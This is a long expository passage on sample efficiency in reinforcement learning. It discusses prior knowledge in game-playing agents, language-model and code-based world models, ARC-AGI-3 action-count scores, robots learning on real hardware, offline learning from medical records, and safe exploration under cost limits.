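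These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much visual knowledge helps people. In the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did before the redrawing, and about 600 times as many after it. If hiding every visual clue slowed people 11-fold here too, they would need about 33,000 actions, still less than a hundredth of the agent's 4 million.

The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals, so the rest of the gap may not be due to a better way of learning. Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to finish the game from 1.8 to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers made another version with reversed gravity, scrambled controls and no visual clues. They struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version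 hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also make people explore too little. In one small game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent that starts with a theory of games

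Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried to build some of this knowledge into an agent called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that something may happen when two of them touch, and that certain events win or lose the game. It still has to learn which rules apply in a particular game.

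EMPA writes each possible set of rules as a short program and rates it by Bayes' rule:

probability of the rules given the play ∝ probability of the play given the rules × prior probability of the rules

If EMPA starts out considering it equally likely that touching a kind of creature kills the player or does nothing, one fatal contact almost rules out the second possibility. EMPA then treats every creature of that kind as deadly, wherever it appears. Even so, the language EMPA uses can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games with ten kinds of object.

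EMPA explores by planning ways to make two kinds of object touch if it has not yet seen them do so. If it has never touched a key, it will plan a long route to one even though nothing on the way gives a reward. Ten kinds of object form only 45 pairs, so there is far less to try than if every new screen counted as a separate state. Once EMPA knows enough of the rules, it simulates the game to find a way to win, and rewards itself for reaching subgoals and getting nearer to them.

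The test used 90 games simpler than Atari's, several of them with very sparse rewards, and 300 human players. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, which is about 1,600 times less.

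EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people in about two thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better on average. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when Double DQN and Rainbow are still acting almost at random.

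This result depended on planned exploration as well as knowledge of objects. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with ε-greedy exploration, it failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in the right order, such as fetching a key to open a door. It still had its knowledge of objects and could plan, but it rarely encountered the events it needed to learn from.

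But EMPA had a large advantage over the other agents. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described games in the same language the researchers had used to write them. The commentary *Building AIs that learn and think like people* objects that much of EMPA is hard-coded and tuned to its own set of games, and that the method would not be feasible on Atari. Still, the experiment shows that the right assumptions can reduce the experience an agent needs by a factor of a thousand or more, though it doesn't show how an agent could get such assumptions for a game that nobody had prepared for it.

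### Language models that can name the goal

Large language models are one possible source of prior knowledge, because their training text covers keys, doors, ladders and video games. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, on the usual list of seven hard-exploration games. At each decision, GPT-4o received four recent screens and chose from a list of actions. It had no training on the games beyond whatever its original data contained. The table compares its scores with Rainbow's at two points in Rainbow's training.

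| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

In Freeway, GPT-4o recognised the character and moved it up the road. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly identified the key as the goal but could not time the jumps and never reached it. It failed in Pitfall! for similar reasons. In Venture, it did not recognise its own character, which is a small pink square.

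Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing–doing gap". It suggests that knowing the goal reduces the experience a player needs only if the player can already carry out the moves, as most people with a joystick can. The prompt also contained no record of earlier attempts, so GPT-4o had little chance to improve with practice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it is not clear whether anyone has tested late-2026 models on the same seven games.

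Older models also explored poorly when timing did not matter. In the same study, four models from OpenAI and Google moved around a five-by-five grid to find a reward. They did well when they knew where it was, but when its position was hidden, they often went back to squares they had already searched, even when prompted to use their record of past positions.

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the visual part of the problem by turning the positions of objects, read from the console's memory, into sentences. The experiments varied the model's knowledge much as Tsividis and colleagues had done with people in Frostbite. In one condition the word "item" replaced nouns such as "ghost", in another the model first read a summary of the game's manual, and in a third it read part of a trained agent's game.

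Three small models, of seven to eight billion parameters each, played 23 games and did far worse than people. The design has two weaknesses as a test of prior knowledge. Every prompt already included a synopsis of the game and its goals, so the manual added less than it had for the Frostbite players. The synopsis also named the objects that the word "item" was meant to hide. The second weakness is that runs stopped after 1,000 steps, which leaves little time for a benefit to appear in games with sparse rewards.

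A better way to measure what a language model contributes is to add one to an agent that already learns and plans. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, did this with UniZero, which searches ahead in a learned world model. At the start of each search, the probability of trying an action is

P(a) = 0.5 × UniZero's own estimate + 0.5 × the language model's estimate

If UniZero gives "open the mailbox" a probability of 0.02 and the language model gives it 0.60, the search starts with their average, 0.31. After this first action, the search relies on the world model alone. Further training adjusts the language model to what works in the game.

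In two text adventures with sparse rewards, the combined agent reached high scores much earlier than UniZero. In a third, UniZero improved faster at first but ended with lower scores. Each result comes from three runs, and the game listed the valid actions at every step, which greatly reduced the search for both agents. One of the four games was Zork I, for which many walkthroughs exist, so the language model may have contributed memorized details of that game as well as common sense.

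### World models written as code

A language model can also help by writing a program that predicts the game, without choosing any actions. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) starts with a recording of less than a minute of play. The language model is given short pieces of the recording and writes hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one regularity. One program might encode the rule that Joe moves left at a speed of 2 when the player presses left on a platform, and another the rule that he dies if he touches a skull.

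Each program gives a probability to every possible value of whatever it predicts, and the full model multiplies them:

p(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

The weights θ set how much each program influences the combined prediction. Suppose Joe's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. A program about pressing left gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and has a weight of 1. A program about walls gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and has a weight of 2. The model raises each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplies the results, which gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. After scaling these to sum to 1, the chance that Joe stops at the wall is 88 per cent. A program that doesn't apply to the situation gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect on the prediction.

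The system fits the weights to the recorded play and discards programs whose weights are very low. A planner then uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions. As the agent plays, the system uses new observations to add programs and update the weights. This approach needs much less data than training a neural world model, because a language model can write a rule from a single clear example.

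In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected the first key after at most 3,000 steps of its own play, roughly a hundredth of what a random agent needs. PPO scored nothing even after 20 million steps. The agent also reached the key in a rearranged version with extra skulls and ladders, for which it had no recording. In Pong, it averaged −12.3, better than PPO's −21 after 100,000 steps but far below PPO's 17 after 20 million.

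The agent had considerable help, though. The recording never showed a reward, but someone made it to illustrate how the game works, so the agent did not have to discover ladders and skulls. The planner requires a known reward function, and if that includes the key, the agent does not have to find out what earns points. The system also works with lists of objects instead of pixels. The software that extracts the objects from the screen was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two.

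In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the language model write one complete program that can run as a copy of the game. From the recorded play, they show it only moments when something unusual happens, such as a contact or a death. They also give it a "skill file" with the object types, the legal actions and the layout of the walls.

The test of the program is to hold one action for eight frames in both the copy and the real game and see whether the player ends up at exactly the same pixel. For the actions the agent chose in Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio's program was right 48.7 per cent of the time and PoE-World's 0.3 per cent. These figures exaggerate the difference in usefulness, because PoE-World deliberately approximates things like falling, and an error of one pixel counts as wrong.

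A language model planning with Mind-Studio's program reached five of eight subgoals in the real game. PoE-World's own planner took too long to finish in this experiment, so Dong and colleagues gave both world models the same language-model planner. The subgoals came in a fixed order, and the agent returned to its last checkpoint whenever it died or got stuck. Returning to a checkpoint is a form of state restoring, so the result is not comparable with a score from ordinary play.

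*From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that code models can also start from images. Its system, PlaySmith, trains an object detector on labelled screenshots and tracks how each object moves after each action. If an object moves differently when the player presses left, the action probably affects it, but if it moves the same way whatever the player does, the game is probably moving it. A language model uses these records to write the predictor and then a controller that plays without further help.

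PlaySmith needed at most 2,400 recorded decisions per game and averaged 0.30 over eight browser games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a controller with access to the game's internal state. The language model it uses averaged 0.10 when it chose every action itself. These results show that an agent can manage without privileged access to object positions, but they don't show that it can find a rare reward, because the games include Flappy Bird and Asteroids but none from the hard-exploration list.

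| System | Games tested | Source of object positions | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA | 90 simple games | supplied by the game | the language in which the games were written |
| PoE-World | Pong, Montezuma's Revenge | detection software adjusted by hand for each game | a recording and a reward function |
| Mind-Studio | four Atari games | the console's memory | wall positions, and in Montezuma's Revenge ordered subgoals and checkpoints |
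| PlaySmith | eight browser games | a detector trained on screenshots | a written description of the game |

Yao and colleagues use a language model to label skills so that an agent can reuse them in new tasks, and they tested this method on Montezuma's Revenge. They too supply a function that turns the game's raw state into a list of facts. Such inputs remove part of the learning problem that DQN and its successors face, so these systems' step counts are not directly comparable with those of agents that see only pixels.

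### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions in unfamiliar games

The Atari games are decades old, so a language model may have read about them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of 135 new games that tests whether an AI system can learn rules it has never seen. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents.

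The games are turn-based, and the score depends on the number of actions. Thinking between actions is free. If people need h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. The human figure h comes from the middle of the range among people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. An AI system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. In practice, official runs stop at five times the human median.

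Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25 per cent. A score of 70 per cent therefore does not mean that the system finished 70 per cent of the games.

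When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Two months later, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models were no better. Scores began to rise in July. The table's figures for Claude Opus 5, and for GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted setup, come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
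|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3 per cent is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one the developer's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. In August, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 if it kept its reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a single setup makes comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

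The adapted setup seems more appropriate for a comparison with people. It gives the model no information about the games, and human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next. Memory seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent on the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

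With the adapted setup and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline counts only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. Astra's notes suggest that it saved actions by describing each game in its own compact notation, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. PoE-World and EMPA are designed to do something similar.

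*DiG-bench* (2026) found that one of Google's Gemini models was about as efficient as people in text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. The model averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, but the medians were almost the same, at 24 and 23. A few people who took very many steps probably account for the difference in the averages.

These models need less experience because they use a lot of expensive computation. The adapted run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $18 for each game they finished.

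ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI systems can now learn some unfamiliar games in as few actions as people need. This does not show that they could do the same in Montezuma's Revenge, because ARC-AGI-3's games wait for the player to move and always respond to an action in the same way. GPT-4o failed in Montezuma's Revenge because of timing, which ARC-AGI-3 deliberately does not test.

### Whether pretraining counts as experience

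Sample efficiency counts only steps in the environment. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra learns a new game in a few dozen or a few hundred steps, and what it read beforehand isn't counted. An agent that starts from random weights has no such earlier training, so one can object that the comparison only moves the data requirement to an earlier stage.

The same objection applies to people. A 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, or 25 billion frames at 60 frames a second. Never Give Up used a similar number, 35 billion, on a single game. However, the person can use this experience for any game and for everything else they do, and a pretrained model's training also serves many tasks.

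One way to account for this is to divide the earlier experience among the tasks it serves. If it amounts to P steps and helps with n tasks, each of which takes m further steps, the cost per task is

P/n + m

If P is a billion and m is 1,000, the total is about a million steps per task with 1,000 tasks and 2,000 steps per task with a million tasks. Nobody knows how many steps of play a page of text is worth, so we can't use the formula to settle the comparison for a real model. But it does explain why the two sides disagree. Someone who wants to know how many trials a new task will take needs only m, while comparing how well two learning methods use data requires including P.

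Memorised solutions are a separate problem because a walkthrough of Montezuma's Revenge contains the results of other people's exploration of that one game, whereas general knowledge about keys helps with many games. Li and colleagues collected their Atari manuals from public websites, so language models have very likely trained on similar pages. This may have helped GPT-4o name the goal in Montezuma's Revenge, although the model still scored zero.

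Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a sign of such practice in the older ARC puzzles, where numbers stand for colours. Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the test's name nor an explanation of the numbers. Developers can also generate large numbers of similar games and train on them. If any did so between March and November 2026, the action counts don't include that practice. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit of such practice by making its private games differ from the public ones.

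Help from people can have the same effect as practice. In one variant of a public ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the software. The software evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games, and no one could tell where that strategy came from by counting the model's actions.

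Researchers can guard against memorised solutions to an old game by changing the game. When PoE-World reached the key in the original Montezuma's Revenge, its language model might have drawn on text about the game in its training data. The result on the rearranged version is better evidence that the system had learned how ladders and skulls work, because no walkthrough of the original describes that map.

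## Learning where each trial is costly or unsafe

Losing a life in an Atari emulator does almost no harm, and the agent can try again at once. On a robot or in a hospital, each step takes real time and a bad action can do lasting damage, so an agent that needs too many steps may not be able to learn there at all.

The table converts three budgets into time and harm. It assumes that one action in 10,000 does damage.

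| Steps | At ten decisions a second | At one a minute | At one a day | Damaging actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 17 hours | 2.7 years | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 69 days | 274 years | 10 |
| 100 million | 116 days | 190 years | 274,000 years | 10,000 |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second can get through the 100,000 steps of the Atari 100k budget in about three hours, while a doctor who adjusts one patient's treatment once a day would need about 274 years. Treating 1,000 patients at once would shorten this to 100 days, but if one action in 10,000 does damage, the expected number of damaging actions would still be ten. The chance of getting through all 100,000 steps without any damage is about 1 in 22,000. These figures assume a constant rate of damage, but an agent probably does more damage early in training, when it acts almost at random.

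### A robot that plays Atari

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine, built mainly at the AI company Keen Technologies, that lets an agent play Atari games in real time. A camera films a five-inch screen, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick and presses its button. The games run on an emulator in a small computer, which displays each reward as a square barcode beside the picture. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

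The agent trained on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, with at least four runs of five and a half hours per game. It received 30 images a second and chose an action every two images, so each run contained about 300,000 decisions, three times the Atari 100k budget. It improved at all six games, and repeated runs gave similar results. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. All six games belong to the Atari 100k set and none is on the hard-exploration list, so the experiment does not test how an agent would find a very rare reward on a physical machine.

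An emulator normally waits for the agent's next action, but this game kept running while the agent decided. The joystick responded about 165 milliseconds after a change on the screen, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action. This delay equals ten frames of the game, or two and a half of the agent's decisions. By the time an action takes effect, the ball in Pong has moved, and the agent has already chosen other actions that have yet to take effect. The network therefore receives a summary of its recent actions along with the image.

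Javed and colleagues had to fix several mechanical problems before the machine could run for weeks. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and a plastic motor fitting broke. After they replaced these plastic parts with metal ones, the joystick began to wear out because the motors moved it too abruptly. Smoother motor settings solved that problem, but the current could then surge when a motor was blocked. The researchers then added software that stops a motor and cuts its power for a millisecond when the current exceeds 1.2 amperes.

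They also tested whether a trained policy would work on a second robot of the same design. After six hours of learning on one robot, the policies scored lower on the other in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved in the two games where the agent kept learning on the second robot. Even a policy learned from real experience may therefore need further trials on each new machine.

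### Robots that learned without a simulator

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four robots with a version of Dreamer, the agent that practises in a learned world model. A four-legged robot that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour, or 72,000 decisions. In the same time, SAC, a widely used algorithm for continuous movements, learned only to roll over. When the researchers began pushing the Dreamer-trained robot, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

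The walking robot received a reward at almost every step, first for being upright and then for its posture and speed. A robot arm that had to move balls from one bin to another had a sparser reward. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball and 10 for dropping it in the other bin, and lost a point for dropping it back in the same one. The arm made two decisions a second and showed little improvement for two hours. After eight hours, or 57,600 decisions, it was moving 2.5 balls a minute, close to the rate of people operating it with a joystick. Rainbow and PPO learned only to pick balls up and drop them back in the same bin.

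The task's designers had removed part of the exploration problem for all three agents. The arm could move up and down only while holding something, and the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. The agents also received a point for grasping, well before the larger reward. Montezuma's Revenge gives no reward before the first key.

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) repeated the walking result on a small four-legged robot with parts costing about $2,200. Two very different algorithms, SAC and Sarsa(λ), each learned to walk in all five of their 80-minute runs. Sarsa(λ) reached 2 to 4 centimetres a second within about an hour, or 7,200 decisions, by choosing among eight half-second leg movements that the researchers had designed. The reward measured progress at every step, so again it was not sparse.

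A leg broke once and took less than ten minutes to repair. The robot also got tangled in its own cables, more often with SAC, and someone had to free it each time. To reduce the risk of damage, Lupu and colleagues had oversized the motors, and they cut SAC's initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes).

The 80 minutes also exclude the search for good settings. For Sarsa(λ), Lupu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings in simulation, with ten random seeds each. Those thousand runs, at 80 minutes each, would have taken 56 days on the real robot. A simulator can therefore save a lot of time on the robot even when the policy is trained entirely there.

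### Arms that start with demonstrations and human help

Robot arms now learn some precise tasks in about an hour, but they rarely start from nothing. In *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an arm learned five tasks, including pushing, inserting and assembling parts, from 20 human demonstrations per task and further practice. The comparison method, HIL-SERL, also learns on the real robot, and a person takes over when the arm is going wrong.

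WorldSample supplements real practice with simulated practice. It slightly alters the actions in a recorded movement, and a world model predicts a video of the result. A second model classifies the altered movement as a success or failure. The world model keeps training on new recordings, including failures, which reduced the squared error in its predicted images by a factor of nearly 90 compared with training on the demonstrations alone.

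Because the predictions still contain errors, the program uses less simulated data when the policy is uncertain. Its weight is

ρ = ρ_max ÷ (1 + κHᵖ)

Here H measures how random the policy's choices are, and κ and p are constants. With κ = 1 and p = 2, simulated data gets a fifth of its maximum weight when H is 2 and four fifths when H is 0.5.

| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: minutes | WorldSample: success | WorldSample: minutes |
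|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% | 30 | 95% | 24 |
| Insertion | 63% | 60 | 95% | 30 |
| Sorting | 66% | 75 | 95% | 50 |
| Picking and placing | 55% | 110 | 84% | 100 |
| Assembly | 10% | 140 | 42% | 120 |
| Average | 56% | 83 | 82% | 64 |

Xue and colleagues also report 59 per cent fewer training steps, but they treat this as saving computation. Physical practice, measured in minutes, fell by only 23 per cent. The larger benefit was a higher success rate for about the same amount of practice.

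Other researchers have tried to reduce the human supervisor's work. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a program to decide when the robot needs help and to perform part of the recovery. On five real tasks, it needed 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, and its average success was 8.6 per cent higher. Each success rate comes from 20 test attempts per task, so one attempt changes a task's result by five points. A later version, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reached an average success rate of 89.67 per cent, but a person or the automated helper controlled the robot during 56 per cent of its training steps.

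### Whether Atari 100k gains carry over to machines

Researchers often justify work on sample efficiency by pointing to the drawbacks of physical trials. Xue and colleagues, for example, write that real-world practice is slow, wears out hardware and can be unsafe. Their experiments measure success, training steps, minutes and interventions, so the results support the claim about time but provide little evidence about wear or injuries. Lupu and colleagues record breakages but don't compare how many each algorithm caused.

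There is only weak evidence that a better score on Atari 100k leads to faster learning on robots. The best support comes from methods used in both settings. Dreamer learned video games from relatively little play and later learned to move balls with a robot arm, where it beat Rainbow and PPO. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) uses a small version of DIAMOND's world model to train a robot arm. These cases show that world models can be useful on robots, but because none of these experiments ran the same group of agents in both settings, they don't show that agents' ranking on Atari 100k predicts their ranking on robots.

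*Physical Atari* comes close to such a test because it uses games from the benchmark, but Javed and colleagues tested only their own agent. That agent trains on each stored moment about four times on average, compared with 256 times for BBF. Its scores average the reward over all of training, including the early mistakes, so they are not comparable with Atari 100k scores.

Running in real time is also a problem for the agents that lead the benchmark. BBF makes eight updates per step, so at 15 decisions a second it would have to make 120 updates a second. On Atari 100k, its training took about five times as long as the play. The emulator could be paused during these updates, but a moving ball or a falling robot can't be. A robot can collect data while another processor trains the network, as Wu and colleagues did with Dreamer, but if training is that much slower than play, the robot will spend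 much of its practice using an outdated policy.

### Training in simulation

The most obvious way to avoid expensive trials is to train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the real machine. A simulator runs faster, doesn't damage equipment, and can restore a saved state, which a physical system cannot do.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a pretrained model completed 1.6 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, before any reinforcement learning and 74.4 per cent afterward. On the longest tasks, it improved from 0.4 to 39 per cent before practising any of them. The researchers also report that its skills carried over to a new robot and to the real world. The model already succeeded about once in 60 attempts when training began, so it did not face the problem of an agent that almost never sees a reward.

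The main risk of training in simulation is that the simulator differs from the real machine in some way that matters. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies for their walking robot in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. They picked ten with a wide range of speeds and tested them on the real robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the robot. Simulation was therefore enough to train a policy that walked, but not to find the fastest one. Testing all 2,304 on the robot to find it would take 16 days, at ten minutes each.

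Researchers can also replace the hand-written simulator with a world model trained on video of real robots. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compared the two approaches on four tasks. Policies trained in the world model had clearly higher success rates on real robots in three of them. Four tasks are too few to establish a general advantage, and the result also depends on how good the simulator was.

### Learning from logged data

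In medicine, researchers can't let an untrained policy choose treatments by trial and error, but they can train one on hospital records of patients' conditions, the treatments doctors chose and the outcomes. Learning from a fixed set of records is called offline reinforcement learning, and it requires no new trials until someone wants to test the trained policy.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models*, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into a set position on a table. The researchers recorded four hours of play at five decisions a second, or 72,000 steps, and trained a world model on it. The policy then learned from scratch inside the model, without demonstrations of the finished task. The recording is about twice as long as the Atari 100k benchmark allows, but has fewer steps. The method suits this task because failed pushes are harmless, so the recording can include many of them.

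Medical records are much less varied, and doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records may not show. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate of severely ill patients from 50 to 40 per cent and that of mildly ill patients from 10 to 8 per cent. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones. About 34 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated ones. If the records leave out how ill each patient was, an agent will estimate that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death, however many such records it learns from.

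An agent that could act would find such an error by trying the drug on randomly chosen patients. An offline agent can't, and Q-learning makes the problem worse because its target uses the highest estimated value among the available actions. If the records contain no examples of a treatment and the network overestimates its value, the policy will choose it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to penalise the agent for leaving the situations covered by the data. This penalty is the opposite of the optimism that makes exploration efficient. It protects patients from untested treatments but also keeps the agent from discovering a better one that no doctor has tried.

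### Starting from demonstrations

A demonstration can remove the long search for a first reward. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) trained a real four-legged robot on at most two five-second recordings per task, which provided up to 500 examples of what to do. The robot learned to walk forward, sideways and backward. It also walked on bricks and grass, although the recordings came from a flat indoor floor.

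Plain imitation, in which a network learns to copy the recorded action for each situation, was much less reliable. In tests on increasingly rough ground, it soon failed, while the researchers' method kept working over a wider range. A perfect demonstration contains no examples of recovering from a stumble, so once a copied policy makes a small error, it is in a situation it has never seen, and its next error is likely to be larger.

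Reinforcement learning can teach the missing recoveries, but only through further practice. The arms in *WorldSample* started with 20 successful demonstrations and still needed between 24 minutes and two hours of practice per task. Even then, they completed the assembly task only 42 per cent of the time. Demonstrations also require someone who can already do the task, so they cannot help find a solution that nobody knows.

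### Keeping exploration within a safety limit

If an agent has to learn on the real system, its designers can limit how much harm it may do. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the reward. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the safety budget. For a delivery robot, the reward might be 10 for each parcel delivered and the cost 1 for each collision. If collisions were simply subtracted from the reward, a robot that caused nine collisions per delivery would still have a positive total. If collisions have a separate limit, no number of deliveries can make up for exceeding it.

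In safe exploration, the agent tries to limit damage while it is still learning, because a limit on the final policy does not protect anyone during training. *SHAPO* (2026) defines the aim as low total damage over all the policies used in training, and adds that an average can hide rare disasters. A policy that causes 1,000 units of damage once in 10,000 attempts has the same expected damage as one that causes 0.1 units every time.

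An agent that may make only a few mistakes can easily miss a rare reward. Take the chain of 20 choices in which one wrong action ends the attempt, and suppose that each wrong action also damages the machine. An agent that remembers its mistakes guesses once at each new choice, so it makes ten damaging mistakes on average before it reaches the reward. If it must stop when the damage exceeds a set number of incidents, its chance of ever finding the reward is as follows:

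| Damaging mistakes allowed | Chance of reaching the reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 100% |

Better memory or more computation would not raise these chances, because the agent cannot tell a dangerous action from a useful one before trying it. It needs information from elsewhere, such as a simulator, a demonstration or a general idea of what is dangerous.

A strict limit can also require more data when each mistake is harmless. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares two requirements for the policy an agent has at the end of training. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an attempt and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of attempts needed is at most proportional to

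- SAH³/ε² if the policy may exceed the safety limit by a small amount
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all

Here ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the limit, and it is at most H, the number of steps in an attempt. If small violations are allowed, the task is no harder than one without a safety limit, but forbidding them multiplies the number of attempts needed by (H/ζ)². For attempts of 100 steps, the agent needs 100 times as many if the margin is 10 units and 10,000 times as many if it is 1 unit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already proved, for a closely related setting, that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

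The reason is that an agent can't measure costs exactly. To be sure of staying within the limit, it has to aim somewhat below it, and so gives up some reward. It can reduce this loss only by measuring costs more precisely, and ten times the precision takes 100 times as many samples. These are worst-case bounds, so they can't be used to tell how hard a particular robot's task is.

Wendl and colleagues avoid harm during training by starting with a policy already known to be safe, though not very good. At each step, their agent, SOOPER, proposes its own action. It then adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over.

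Suppose the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2. SOOPER's world model predicts a further cost of 2, and its uncertainty adds 1.5. The total of 5.5 is over budget, so SOOPER uses the safe policy. After more experience nearby, the uncertainty might add only 0.5, which would bring the total to 4.5, and the agent could try the action. The agent can therefore try more actions as it learns. It decides where to explore by practising in the world model, where it earns a bonus for uncertain situations and mistakes do no harm.

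Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every training episode with high probability. It was also safer and earned more reward than earlier methods on two sets of simulated tasks, and they tested it on a real machine. The proof assumes that the first policy is safe, that the model's error margins contain the truth, and that small changes in an action have limited effects. The last assumption fails in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where jumping one step too late can be fatal.

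### When steps cost almost nothing

Many tasks have a fast simulator, which makes the number of steps matter very little. *PufferLib 2.0* (2025), a software library for reinforcement learning, trains agents on Atari at up to 30,000 steps a second. At that speed, the customary run of 50 million steps takes 28 minutes. DIAMOND needs 98 hours to learn from 100,000 steps, and in that time an agent running at this speed could take more than 10 billion. PufferAI, the library's developer, reports that *PufferLib 3.0* trains small networks at about 10 billion steps an hour on simple arcade games written for speed.

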